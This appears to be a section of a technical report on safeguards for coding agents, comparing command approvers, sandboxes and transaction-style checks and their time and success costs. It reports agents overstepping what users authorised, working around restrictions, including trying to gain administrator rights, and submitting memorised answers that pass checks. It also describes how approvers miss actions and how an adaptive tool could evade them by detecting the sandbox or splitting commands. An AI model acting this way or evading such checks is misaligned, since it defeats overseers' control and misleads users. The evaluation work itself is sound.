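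### Approvers that read the command

An approver can stop a harmful command before it runs. The simplest approver is a list of rules. For example, OpenAI lets its employees' agents run `gh pr view` and `gh pr list` outside the sandbox without approval, because these commands only read pull requests. Rules are fast and predictable, but nobody can write one for every command, so Claude Code and Codex can also have a model decide whether to allow a command.

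Claude Code's version, auto mode, is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In Codex, a user or administrator has to select the equivalent, which OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes.

| | Auto mode in Claude Code | Auto-review in Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions it reviews | Most shell commands, web requests and file changes outside the project | Only actions that need to leave the sandbox or otherwise require approval |
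| What the reviewing model reads | The user's messages and the agent's actions | The same, plus tool outputs and the agent's visible messages |
| After a refusal | The agent looks for a safer way | The agent looks for a safer way or asks the user |
| After repeated refusals | Manual approval after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

Anthropic withholds tool outputs from the reviewing model so that planted text can't influence it, and withholds the agent's own messages so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. This leaves the reviewer without some context. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent found the job's number in a real search or made it up. Anthropic has since given the reviewer some facts that are hard to fake, such as the state of the Git repository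 before a command that could discard unsaved work.

Auto mode's reviewer works in two stages. A fast filter first makes a yes-or-no decision, erring towards blocking. The model then reasons carefully about only the actions that the filter flags. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the second stage reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it raised the share of missed actions from 6.6% to 17% in a set of 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, it took "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

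Codex's reviewer checks far fewer actions because the sandbox lets most of them run without review. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 internal actions, of which the sandbox allowed 9,280. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer way in four cases and asked the user in three. In synthetic tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions, but it never checks a harmful action that the sandbox allows, such as deleting `.env.old` from the workspace.

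Both companies' tests leave out many difficult cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on requests that deliberately left the target or the risk unclear. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, partly because it doesn't review file edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all the changes. Among the actions it did review, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Everyday requests are usually clearer, so these rates describe how auto mode handles ambiguity and shouldn't be read as its failure rates in normal work.

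Anthropic has strengthened auto mode since that test in April. After two weeks of simulated attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, the share of attacks that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7%. Clearer policies also help other approvers. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) tested models built to make such decisions. When given definitions of the rules, OpenAI's model caught 87.7% of violations and raised false alarms on 3.0% of acceptable actions. When given examples, it caught 98.1% and raised false alarms on 1.1%.

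Better instructions can't supply information that is missing from the command's text, as in the `cargo build` example. `make clean` might delete only the `build` directory, or it might delete `src` and `.git`, depending on the project's Makefile. Auto mode can take account of a script that the agent wrote earlier in the session, but not the contents of a script that came with the project.

### Running the command before approving it

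Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper that runs each command first and then decides whether to keep its effects. It works as follows:

1. Caper takes a snapshot of the container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there without a network connection, records its system calls, and holds back the output.
3. It condenses the record into a short report of changed files, attempted connections, output and reads of secrets. For small text files, the report includes the changed lines.
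4. A model compares these effects with the user's request.
5. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the changes and returns the output, so the command doesn't have to run twice. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

In one test, the user asked for `make migrate`, which updated a database but also dropped three tables. Auto mode allowed the command. Caper's report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the approver blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script.

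The researchers used two benchmarks. SABER has 682 tasks in which a legitimate request can lead to harm, such as a leaked key or deleted data. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which a tool does what the user asked but also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. Each YoloFS-Ext task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the safe version is always a mistake.

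The evaluation compared Caper with six existing systems. CARE checks commands against rules and sends unclear cases to a model. TS-Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard are models for judging safety. The other two are auto mode and the staging file system YoloFS. GLM-5.3-Flash was the agent throughout.

| System | Harmful outcomes, SABER | Harmful outcomes, YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
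| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0.0% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The fairest comparison is between auto mode and Caper inside Claude Code, because both used the same harness, agent and reviewing model. Caper had about a third fewer harmful outcomes than auto mode on SABER and almost nine-tenths fewer on YoloFS-Ext. The larger gain is unsurprising because the researchers designed YoloFS-Ext so that the command alone would not reveal the harm. They also corrected errors in SABER's scoring, but Caper had the lowest rate of harmful outcomes under the original scoring too.

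Caper made the agent safer on SABER, but the agent also finished less of its work. It completed 48.6% of the tasks without harm, compared with 57.4% when it had no approver, because it more often declined or stopped to ask.

### Observed and predicted effects

A cheaper design would have a model read the scripts and predict what a command will do. The researchers tested this on YoloFS-Ext with the same reviewing model:

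| What the approver knows | Harmful outcomes | Safe twins blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The approver prevented at least as much harm with predictions as with observations, but with predictions it still blocked most of the harmless tools. These included every harmless compiled program, because the predicting model couldn't read compiled code. The difference in harm was four tasks out of 102 and may be due to chance, since each system ran each task only once. The difference in false blocks is far too large to be due to chance.

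Observed effects don't make up for a poor approver. With a weaker model as the approver, using observed effects reduced false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harmful outcomes rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

The comparison with YoloFS shows why it matters who judges the changes. YoloFS also detects changed files, but it leaves the decision to the agent that ran the command. The agent rolled back its changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only three of those ended in harm. Of the 36 tasks where it didn't roll back, 33 ended in harm. An independent approver would have caught many of these. But the test ended before the final review, when a careful user could still have rejected the staged changes.

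### Caper's delay and limits

Caper's approver took a median of 3.2 seconds per decision, about the same as an approver without the effects report. Running the command in the sandbox added about 0.5 seconds if the approver allowed the command and 1.5 seconds if it didn't. The agent needed about ten approvals per SABER task, which adds up to roughly 40 seconds. Model costs rose from $0.006 to $0.019 per task.

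Restoring the snapshot reverses only changes to the container's files. If Ana's development server were running in the container, it would no longer be running after a blocked command. Restoring also can't undo messages sent to other computers, so the researchers turned the network off. An operator can allow access to a package registry, but then a command can send data there before the approver has seen what it did.

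Caper reviews only shell commands, so it does not test-run harmful edits made with the harness's own file tool. Its approver also reads tool outputs, which auto mode hides by design, so text planted in those outputs could influence the decision.

Neither benchmark includes an attacker who knows about Caper and adapts to it. A malicious tool could detect the sandbox and behave well, or wait before doing damage. It could also split a harmful change across several commands that each look harmless. The low rates in the table therefore apply to mistakes and simple traps, and a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

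### Checking the whole task

Some harm arises only when several acceptable steps are combined. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent investigating a server failure. The agent reads a log that contains an access key, then sends colleagues a summary of the log on Slack. Both steps are part of the job, but together they could expose the key.

Cordon treats the whole task like a database transaction. It records where each result came from, so a summary of a log that contains a secret key can be traced to that log even if the key no longer appears word for word. It makes file changes in a separate copy of the workspace and puts outgoing messages in a queue. At the end of the task, it checks the files, the queue and the origin of each result together. It then commits everything, discards everything, or asks a person about a particular action.

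This could also stop the stranger from getting the prices Ana's suppliers charge posted in a comment, because Cordon's record would link the comment's text to the private repository. The queue is less suitable when the agent needs a reply to its action, such as when it opens a pull request to see whether the automatic tests pass.

The researchers tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Defences modelled on existing approaches, such as checks on single actions, sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14 and detected another five too late. Cordon stopped all 45. But the researchers designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for and used simplified versions of the other defences. The result supports checking whole tasks but doesn't show that Cordon would stop every attack in practice.

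Cordon's effect on speed depends on what happens to the risky actions:

| Setting | Mean time per workflow, with approval waits | Model calls in all 45 workflows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without Cordon | 25.55 s | 162 |
| Cordon, rejecting risky actions | 23.64 s | 125 |
| Cordon, approving them | 31.35 s | 119 |
| Cordon, with a mixture of both | 31.12 s | 127 |

Without the approval waits, the workflows took about a quarter less time with Cordon than without it. The researchers say this is because Cordon often ended an unsafe run early, while the unprotected agent went on to prepare and carry out the harmful action. That doesn't fully explain why the agent also made fewer model calls when Cordon approved everything. In any case, a harmless task has no unsafe part to cut short, so Ana shouldn't expect Cordon to speed up her ordinary work.

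For harmless tasks, the researchers report how many the agent completed, but not how long they took. With Cordon, the agent solved 90.0% of a subset of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, compared with 87.5% without it. It solved every task in a subset of Terminal-Bench both with and without Cordon. In the risky workflows, Cordon's processing took 22–23% of the time, not counting approval waits. If that share were the same in harmless tasks, they would take about 30% longer than without Cordon. The delay could be greater in a large project, because Cordon copies the workspace before it runs a command.

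## How much time do the limits cost or save?

A sandbox built from the operating system's own features can add as little as five thousandths of a second to a command. Preparing a fresh environment can take minutes, and an approval prompt stops the agent for as long as it takes somebody to answer. A task's duration is the sum of these delays and the work itself:

```
total time = S + N × (m + c + d) + P × w + R
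```

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| S | Time to start the sandbox and prepare its files |
| N | Number of commands |
| m | Model time per command |
| c | Running time per command without limits |
| d | Time the limits add to each command |
| P | Number of approval prompts |
| w | Wait per prompt |
| R | Work repeated after refusals |

A sandbox increases S and d but lowers P, because most commands inside it run without approval. It can therefore make a task faster overall.

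The delay d includes only time the agent spends waiting. A snapshot that finishes while the model is preparing its reply adds nothing, whereas the full copy in Yan's trial added 1.82 seconds. Waiting for memory on a crowded machine also counts.

### How the time divides in practice

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex for their everyday work. The agents took a mean of 4.3 minutes and a median of 38 seconds to answer a request. Tools, mostly shell commands, accounted for about 60% of that time and the model for about 41%, with a little overlap. Calls longer than a minute made up 4% of all tool calls but 85% of the tool time.

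Some of this tool time is spent waiting. Claude Code logs only when the model requested a tool and when the result came back, so its tool time includes any time a person spent on an approval prompt. Codex also logs how long the command ran, and 18.6% of its tool time fell outside the command. This gap was 0.13 seconds for the median call and at least 10 seconds for the 1% of calls with the longest gaps. Zhu and colleagues suspect that approvals cause the long gaps but can't confirm this from the logs.

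Commands take a smaller share of the time in benchmarks. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports an average of 39% across three coding benchmarks. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) gives 13% to 48%, depending on the tasks and the harness, plus up to 9% for the harness's own processing.

These figures leave out start-up time, S, which can be the largest term after model time. In the 144 runs that Zheng and colleagues recorded, start-up took 31–48% of the total task time, the model 40–45% and tools 13–24%. Tasks averaged 5.8 minutes with one model and 10.8 with the other, so start-up averaged at least 1.8 minutes.

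### Starting a sandbox

Most of that start-up time went into preparing files, and the rest into starting Claude Code. The researchers used Podman, an alternative to Docker, and Podman had to adjust the ownership of the files in each container image before the container could start. The images averaged 3.5 GB, and larger ones took longer. The figures don't include downloading the images.

The isolation itself starts much faster. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) timed a command that only prints a word. Its sandbox, which uses Landlock and seccomp, added about 5 milliseconds. The same command took about 44 times as long in a new Docker container, or roughly a quarter of a second.

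*Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025) compares containers with gVisor and with two systems that run containers in small virtual machines, Kata Containers and Firecracker. Moore and Zenla work for Edera, which makes a competing product, but they ran all the systems on the same machine.

| What starts | Time | Measured by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landlock and seccomp sandbox | 0.005 s added | Wang and Zheng |
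| Docker container | 0.57 s | Moore and Zenla |
| gVisor container | 0.68 s | Moore and Zenla |
| Kata Containers | 1.9 s | Moore and Zenla |
| Firecracker | 2.4 s | Moore and Zenla |

All the images in the second study were already on the machine. The Firecracker figure covers the whole container start, so it is higher than figures for the virtual machine's boot alone.

Choosing a virtual machine over a container therefore adds about two seconds to S if the runner keeps the same machine for the whole session. If the runner starts a new machine for every command, the two seconds are added to d instead, and a task with 60 commands takes about two minutes longer.

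On a developer's own computer, even a short delay can rule out a design. Haugland (2026) explains in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that Cursor chose Seatbelt over virtual machines on macOS because of the virtual machines' start-up delay and memory use. On Linux, the slowest part of Cursor's sandbox is finding the files the user has told the agent to ignore and covering them with unreadable copies.

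### Slower builds and file access

Once a command is running, the added time depends on how often it calls the kernel. According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, calculations run at full speed because the processor executes them directly. System calls take longer because gVisor's second kernel has to handle them, and opening or changing many files can be much slower. The guide's tests mostly use an old, slow configuration, so they show which operations slow down but not by how much in a current version.

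In a test by Moore and Zenla, a program that searched for prime numbers ran equally fast under gVisor and Docker. *Caging the Agents* estimates that gVisor made sequential file reads 20–40% slower in one deployment and added 2–5 milliseconds to each new network connection. Installing packages involves thousands of small files, so gVisor will probably slow it more than it slows a long calculation.

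Compiling a large program combines calculation with many system calls. Moore and Zenla timed a build of the Linux kernel, but they compare the other systems only with their own product, which took 5% longer than Docker and was "59% faster than gVisor" and 52% faster than Kata. If "faster" means a higher speed, gVisor took about 1.7 times as long as Docker and Kata about 1.6 times. If it means less time, the figures are about 2.6 and 2.2. These are a vendor's results from January 2025, so an operator who depends on long builds should time one under each system.

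Limits that noticeably slow a build may hardly slow a whole agent session. *ActPlane* (2026) describes a system that runs inside the Linux kernel and checks programs' actions against a policy. With 32 rules, it added 6.5% to the time taken by a kernel build but only 1.9% to that of a replayed agent session, because the agent spent much of its time waiting for the model. No action broke a rule in these tests, so the results don't include the time an agent would lose when an action is refused.

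Isolation could also waste time by making tests fail that would pass in an ordinary container. In *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, Tan, Liu and Chen (2026) ran 74,379 test cases both in ordinary containers and under gVisor. After they fixed several bugs in gVisor, 86.91% of the cases passed under gVisor and 86.78% passed in ordinary containers.

Tan and colleagues didn't compare running times, but two of their cases show how a sandbox can slow work down indirectly. In one, a bug in gVisor made the terminal program `tmux` use 96.6% of a processor core while idle. In the other, slower system calls made an existing fault in a build more likely to appear, in which one part of the build deleted a folder while another was still writing to it. Splitting the command in two solved the problem.

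### Prepared images and ready-started sandboxes

Since most of S is spent preparing files, a runner can save more time by preparing them in advance than by choosing a lighter kind of isolation. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container for a Python program that needed three large packages. With nothing stored on the machine, the container took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the layer with the packages.

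An image that is already on the machine avoids the download, but Python still has to load the packages. The researchers timed this for each package separately:

| How the package loads | Time |
| --- | --- |
| From disk, with nothing compiled | 2.74–7.28 s |
| From disk, compiled in advance | 1.00–2.80 s |
| From a memory snapshot taken after loading | 0.29–0.42 s |

One snapshot with every popular package would be too large to restore quickly. In tests, a restore took about 0.32 seconds plus 0.31 seconds for every 100 MB, so a 1 GB snapshot would take more than three seconds. Readie therefore keeps several small snapshots and picks the one that should start each program soonest. Compared with existing methods using the same amount of storage, it shortened start-up by a factor of 3 to 22 and whole runs by a factor of 1.3 to 3.3.

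Agents often discover what they need partway through a session, so no preparation covers everything. Sivaraman and colleagues examined 6,833 agent sessions and found that in 30.8% of them, the agent loaded new packages after its first step.

Restoring a sandbox from a backup can also save time on web projects. Cloudflare says that starting one of its sandboxes, copying the axios project into it and installing the packages takes 30 seconds, while restoring the same state from a backup takes two seconds. This is a single example from a vendor, but the saving is plausible because the restore skips the installation. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex also keeps prepared containers to save setup time.

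Smaller environments are also easier to keep ready. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) replaces container images with packed environments of about 100 MB each, which it isolates using namespaces. If several agents work on one project, each needs its own copy of the files. *Aegis OS* (2026) reports that a copy-on-write clone of a 1,000-file project took 6.3 milliseconds on a Mac, while Git took 125 milliseconds to create a separate working copy. On Ext4, which can't share file data this way, the Aegis OS method took 35.1 milliseconds, slightly longer than an ordinary copy.

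Moore and Zenla suggest starting virtual machines in advance and keeping them idle until a task arrives, which removes almost all of the start-up delay. Idle machines normally take up memory, although Edera says its own use almost none while they wait.

### What sharing a cache gives up

A cache saves the most time when many tasks share it, but sharing can also let one task affect another. Suppose two of Ana's sessions use the same writable `node_modules`. A hijacked agent in one session could alter zod, and the other session would run the altered copy with that session's access to files and accounts. Making the shared folder read-only for both sessions prevents this, but a trusted process then has to install the packages and replace them when security fixes come out.

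Memory needs more care than files. Sivaraman and colleagues warn that letting different requests share live memory can weaken the isolation between them. Readie instead creates a separate container from the snapshot for each request and destroys it afterwards. Even then, the operator has to take the snapshot before any password or private file enters memory, because every copy will contain it. The operator should also destroy a sandbox started in advance after one session, or the next user may find the previous user's files.

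### What the figures on approval prompts measure

Anthropic and Cursor both report that sandboxes interrupt people less, but they counted different things.

| Figure | What the company counted | What it doesn't reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 84% fewer | Permission prompts in Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code with the sandbox | The number of users and tasks, and the time saved |
| 40% less often | Stops by Cursor's sandboxed agents, compared with unsandboxed ones | What counts as a stop, and whether the tasks were similar |
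| 93% | Prompts that Claude Code users approve | Whether they read them, and how long they took |

Anthropic published the first figure in October 2025, when Claude Code asked before most commands by default. A product that already asks less often has fewer prompts to remove. Haugland gives the second figure and says that the sandbox saves users "hours of manual review and approval", but doesn't show how Cursor measured those hours. About a third of requests on supported systems ran in the sandbox at the time. If people used the sandbox more for simple tasks, the simplicity of those tasks would explain part of the difference.

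The third figure, from Anthropic's account of auto mode, suggests that most waits are wasted because the person approves the action anyway. But if Ana approves 93% of 20 prompts, she still refuses one or two, and those may be the ones that matter.

None of the three figures measures how quickly agents finish. An agent that stops once instead of ten times can still lose an hour if the user is at lunch when it stops. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, users took a median of 1.4 minutes to send their next message, and one pause in ten lasted more than 20 minutes. These pauses came between requests, not at approval prompts, but they give an idea of how long an agent may wait for someone who has turned to other work.

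The sandbox can also replace prompts with failed commands, which add to R. When Cursor first tested its sandbox, agents kept retrying blocked commands without asking for more access. Cursor then changed the harness to report which limit caused each failure and, in some cases, to suggest asking for permission. Agents then recovered much better and their benchmark results improved, though Haugland gives no figures for either.

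Zheng and colleagues found that repeated test runs took 7.4% of the time with one model and 20.5% with the other. Most of these runs don't belong in R, because the agents were checking their own changes, which they would also do without a sandbox.

### Sixty commands in Ana's shop

Suppose Ana's agent runs 60 commands to add a discount code to her shop. Each takes 8 seconds of model time and 4 seconds to run. Without limits, the task takes 60 × (8 + 4) = 720 seconds, or 12 minutes. The table adds one control at a time, on the assumption that Ana needs 30 seconds to notice, read and answer a prompt, and that no command fails because of a limit.

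| Control | Calculation | Time added | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operating-system sandbox | 60 × 0.005 s | 0.3 s | 0.04% |
| One small virtual machine for the session | 1 × 2.4 s | 2.4 s | 0.3% |
| New container for each command | 60 × 0.57 s | 34 s | 5% |
| New small virtual machine for each command | 60 × 2.4 s | 144 s | 20% |
| Check of every command | 60 × 3.7 s | 222 s | 31% |
| 20 approval prompts | 20 × 30 s | 600 s | 83% |
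| 84% fewer prompts | 3.2 × 30 s | 96 s | 13% |

The 3.7 seconds is roughly how long Caper takes to run a command, examine its effects and allow it. The last row applies Anthropic's percentage to Ana's 20 prompts, although her results may differ from the company's. Under those assumptions, the sandbox adds 0.3 seconds and saves her 504.

If the agent retries a blocked command three times, it loses 3 × 12 = 36 seconds, so 14 such episodes would cancel out the 504 seconds saved.

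### When the ranking changes

Checking every command takes less time than asking Ana 20 times only if she needs more than about 11 seconds per prompt. A sandbox reduces the 20 prompts to 3.2, and checking every command is faster than asking her those only if she needs more than about 69 seconds for each.

| Ana's response | Check of every command | 20 prompts | 84% fewer prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
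| 10 s, because she is watching | 222 s | 200 s | 32 s |
| 30 s | 222 s | 600 s | 96 s |
| 90 s, because she is doing other work | 222 s | 1,800 s | 288 s |
| Asleep for 8 hours | 222 s | About 8 hours | About 8 hours, unless no prompt appears |

In the overnight run, a single prompt holds up the task until morning, so cutting prompts by 84% hardly helps. If each of the 20 prompts independently had an 84% chance of disappearing, all 20 would disappear in about 3% of runs. The automatic check adds less than four minutes to a task that has all night to finish. For unattended work, Ana needs either a sandbox that permits everything the task requires or an approver that doesn't need her input.

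She could also combine the two and have a model review only the commands that need to leave the sandbox. These made up about 7% of OpenAI's sample of internal actions. At that rate, four or five of Ana's 60 commands would need review, adding about 16 seconds at 3.7 seconds each.

The added time also depends on the kind of work. If the task includes a build that takes ten minutes in an ordinary container, running the build under gVisor could add seven minutes or more at the slowdowns that Moore and Zenla report. That is more than checking every command would add. With a faster model, the checks add a larger percentage to the total time. If each reply took 2 seconds instead of 8, the task would take 360 seconds without limits, and the same 222 seconds of checking would add 62%.

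## Do agents finish less work when their access is restricted?

Agents do finish less work under tight limits, but nearly half of the loss in one large test came from tasks that the limits had made impossible. A limit can reduce an agent's output in three ways:

- The task becomes impossible. If Ana asks her agent to commit its fix while `.git` is read-only, no permitted command will do it.
- The task takes a longer route. If the agent can't reach the usual site for a package, it may find a copy elsewhere or build the package from source, and it may run out of time.
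- The agent gives up, although a permitted route exists.

If a restriction makes a task impossible, the remedy is a different limit. If the agent can still finish by a longer route, it needs a larger budget, and if it gives up, it needs better information.

### The same tasks at three levels

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 at three levels of restriction. Each agent was a model in a harness, such as Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code or GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and attempted every task three times at each level. The success rates below are averages of the twelve agents' published results.

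| Level | What the agent can do | Average success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No limits | Act as administrator, write anywhere, reach any site | 73.7% |
| Ordinary user | The same, but without administrator rights | 61.4% |
| Strict | Also write only in the workspace and a few other folders, and reach only 205 listed sites | 59.4% |

Like the sandboxes described earlier, the strict level still lets the agent read almost the whole disk. The operating system enforced the limits, and the agents received only ordinary error messages.

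This design separates the effect of the access limits from the difficulty of the tasks, because the tasks, agents and time limits stayed the same. The model providers' safety filters interfered with some runs, but about as often without access limits (28 runs) as at the strict level (29).

The researchers then checked which tasks were still possible at the strict level. The benchmark's own solutions still worked for 50 tasks, and the researchers wrote new solutions that stayed within the limits for another 32. The other seven had no solution within the limits. Six require the agent to write to a locked system folder, and one needs a file from a site that isn't on the allowed list.

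Across all the agents, the strict limits reduced the number of successful runs from 2,360 to 1,903. The study's tables give enough detail to divide the 457 lost successes by cause:

| Cause | Successes lost |
| --- | --- |
| The limits made the task impossible | 203 |
| The benchmark's check missed a valid solution | 36 |
| The agent failed a task that was still possible | 218 |

The missed solutions came from checks that looked only in the usual places. In one task, agents built the database program SQLite in their workspace, but the check searched only the administrator's folders and failed every run. With a corrected check, 80.6% of those runs passed. An operator's own automatic tests may also miss programs outside the usual folders.

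Most of the other failures were predictable. Success fell from 70.3% to 54.5% on the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, but only from 73.8% to 71.8% on the 50 tasks whose usual solution still worked, and the smaller drop may be chance. The two groups were about equally hard without limits, so difficulty doesn't explain the gap. An operator can therefore predict many of these failures by running a known solution inside the sandbox before giving the task to an agent. *Aletheia* (2026) similarly runs a task with full and with reduced permissions, and flags a permission as unnecessary if the task's tests still pass without it.

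Most of the loss came from removing administrator rights. On the 82 possible tasks, success fell from 72.5% to 66.9% when the agents became ordinary users, and to 65.1% at the strict level. Ana's agent runs as an ordinary user with or without a sandbox, so the final drop of 1.8 percentage points is the better estimate of her loss. She would probably lose more if she blocked the network completely, because the strict level still allowed the main package sites.

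### Longer routes

When agents succeeded at the strict level, they used 13% more time and 26% more tokens than in their successful runs of the same tasks without limits. On the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, they used 36% more time and 70% more tokens. Other runs never reached the end:

| Outcome on the 82 possible tasks | No limits | Strict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 72.5% | 65.1% |
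| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.7% |

Agents may have given up more often than the reported 2.7%, because the study counts a failed run as an early stop only if it was among the shortest tenth of runs for its task. An agent that searched for half an hour and then reported that it couldn't continue would count as having a wrong solution.

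The agents differed in whether they lost more success or more money. These are the results for five of them, with the cost of attempting all 82 possible tasks once:

| Model | Success, no limits | Success, strict | Cost, no limits | Cost, strict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 81.7% | 79.3% | $45 | $76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.5% | 79.3% | $42 | $52 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.8% | 70.7% | $197 | $267 |
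| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.5% | 57.3% | $13 | $14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.4% | 58.9% | $104 | $125 |

Grok's success rate fell only slightly under the limits, but its runs cost much more. The seven impossible tasks accounted for 39% of its total bill at the strict level. They cost about $48, compared with just over $1 without limits.

These results depend on both the model and the harness. When the researchers moved GPT-5.6 Luna from Codex to Grok Build, its success rate without any limits fell from 71.9% to 34.5%, a larger drop than any restriction caused. Small differences between agents may also be due to chance, since there were only three attempts per task.

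To see where the extra money went, Davidovich and colleagues ran Luna 100 times on each of two tasks, with and without the strict limits. Under the limits, success on one task stayed at about 84%, but the median cost rose 2.9-fold. On the other, success fell from 90% to 29% and the median cost tripled. The researchers attribute the added cost almost entirely to the agent working around the limits by rebuilding its tools from source or looking for substitute data. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

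Restricting an agent's tools, rather than its access, can save money. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) compares Claude Code and Codex with their usual tools, with only a shell, and with only a tool for executing code. The code tool alone was cheaper than the best alternative in three of the four combinations of agent and task type, but only two of these savings were statistically significant. It was more expensive for Claude Code on SWE-bench, mostly on tasks that the agent failed at least once.

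### What agents do after a refusal

At the strict level, about a third of the runs with complete records hit at least one refusal. In the 200 restricted runs that the researchers read, agents most often reacted by looking for another route.

One task needed an extra package for R, a statistics language. In 31 of 36 runs, the package's usual site refused the connection. The agents tried one copy of the site after another until they found the package in a permitted Ubuntu repository. Nearly all of them calculated the right answer. But each had set the package's location only in its own script, so the benchmark's check, which used a new R session, couldn't find it. The success rate fell from 88.9% to zero, although most of the work was done.

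Whether agents repeated a refused action depended on the error. Runs with at least one connection refused by the proxy averaged 10.5 such refusals, and an estimated 62% of all network refusals were for a destination to which the agent had already been refused access. Package installers retry automatically, so the model didn't choose all of these attempts. The researchers found no repeated attempts after "Read-only file system" or "Operation not permitted". Agents and installers may treat network errors as temporary and file errors as final.

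Some agents submitted an answer they hadn't worked out when they couldn't get the data. One of the impossible tasks was to report the number of tokens in a dataset. In at least 13 runs, the agent submitted exactly the expected number, although the limits blocked the file it needed. In one run that the researchers describe, the agent had never retrieved the data. The model may have memorised the number in training. The check tested only for the right digits, so the number passed.

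Agents in this test had nobody to ask, unlike those in OpenAI's internal sample, which turned to the user after some refusals. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some workarounds are legitimate, such as installing a package from a permitted repository, but trying to become the administrator breaks a rule. Davidovich and colleagues count refused actions without distinguishing these cases, so their figures don't give a rate of rule violations.

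A refusal can also stop work that no rule forbids. Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, collected 64 refused commands from seven weeks of using Claude Code on a program that simulates fluid flow. In 54 cases, the agent had chained several commands in one line and only one of them broke a rule. For example, when it asked to delete the old build folder, configure a new build and compile it, the rule against deletion blocked all three steps. A harness could avoid some of this by reporting which command broke the rule, so that the agent can run the others separately.

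Agents would run into fewer refusals if they considered the limits while planning. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which six of eleven agents each chose a tool with more rights than they needed in over 30% of cases. Training can reduce this habit without harming general tool use, according to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026).

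### Limits that the model writes itself

An operator could ask the model to list the permissions it needs before it starts a task. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* introduces AuthBench, a set of 120 terminal tasks that test how well models do this. The model reads the task, inspects the environment and writes a policy that sets which files the agent may read, change or execute. Automatic checks determine whether the agent can complete the task under that policy, and whether an attack succeeds.

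Leading models often wrote policies that left out permissions the task required and granted others it didn't use, including access to sensitive files. More reasoning didn't solve the problem, but made each model more consistent in writing either loose or tight policies.

Splitting the decision about access into two steps worked better. The model first simulated the task and listed all the access it might need, then reviewed each entry and removed any it couldn't justify. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to be too strict, and attacks succeeded less often with every model tested.

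AuthBench is less useful for measuring how much limits reduce the work agents finish. If an agent fails, the model may have left out a required permission, or the task may have been too hard. The human-reviewed list of required permissions helps identify missing ones. But the 15.8% figure comes from comparing two ways of writing a policy, not the same agent with and without limits.

### When the agent can't run the tests

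A sandbox can also limit what an agent can do by lacking the packages that the project's tests need. Yang and colleagues compared two sandboxes without network access in their study of context costs. In one, the agent could read and edit the code but couldn't run the tests. The other had a read-only Python environment in which the tests worked.

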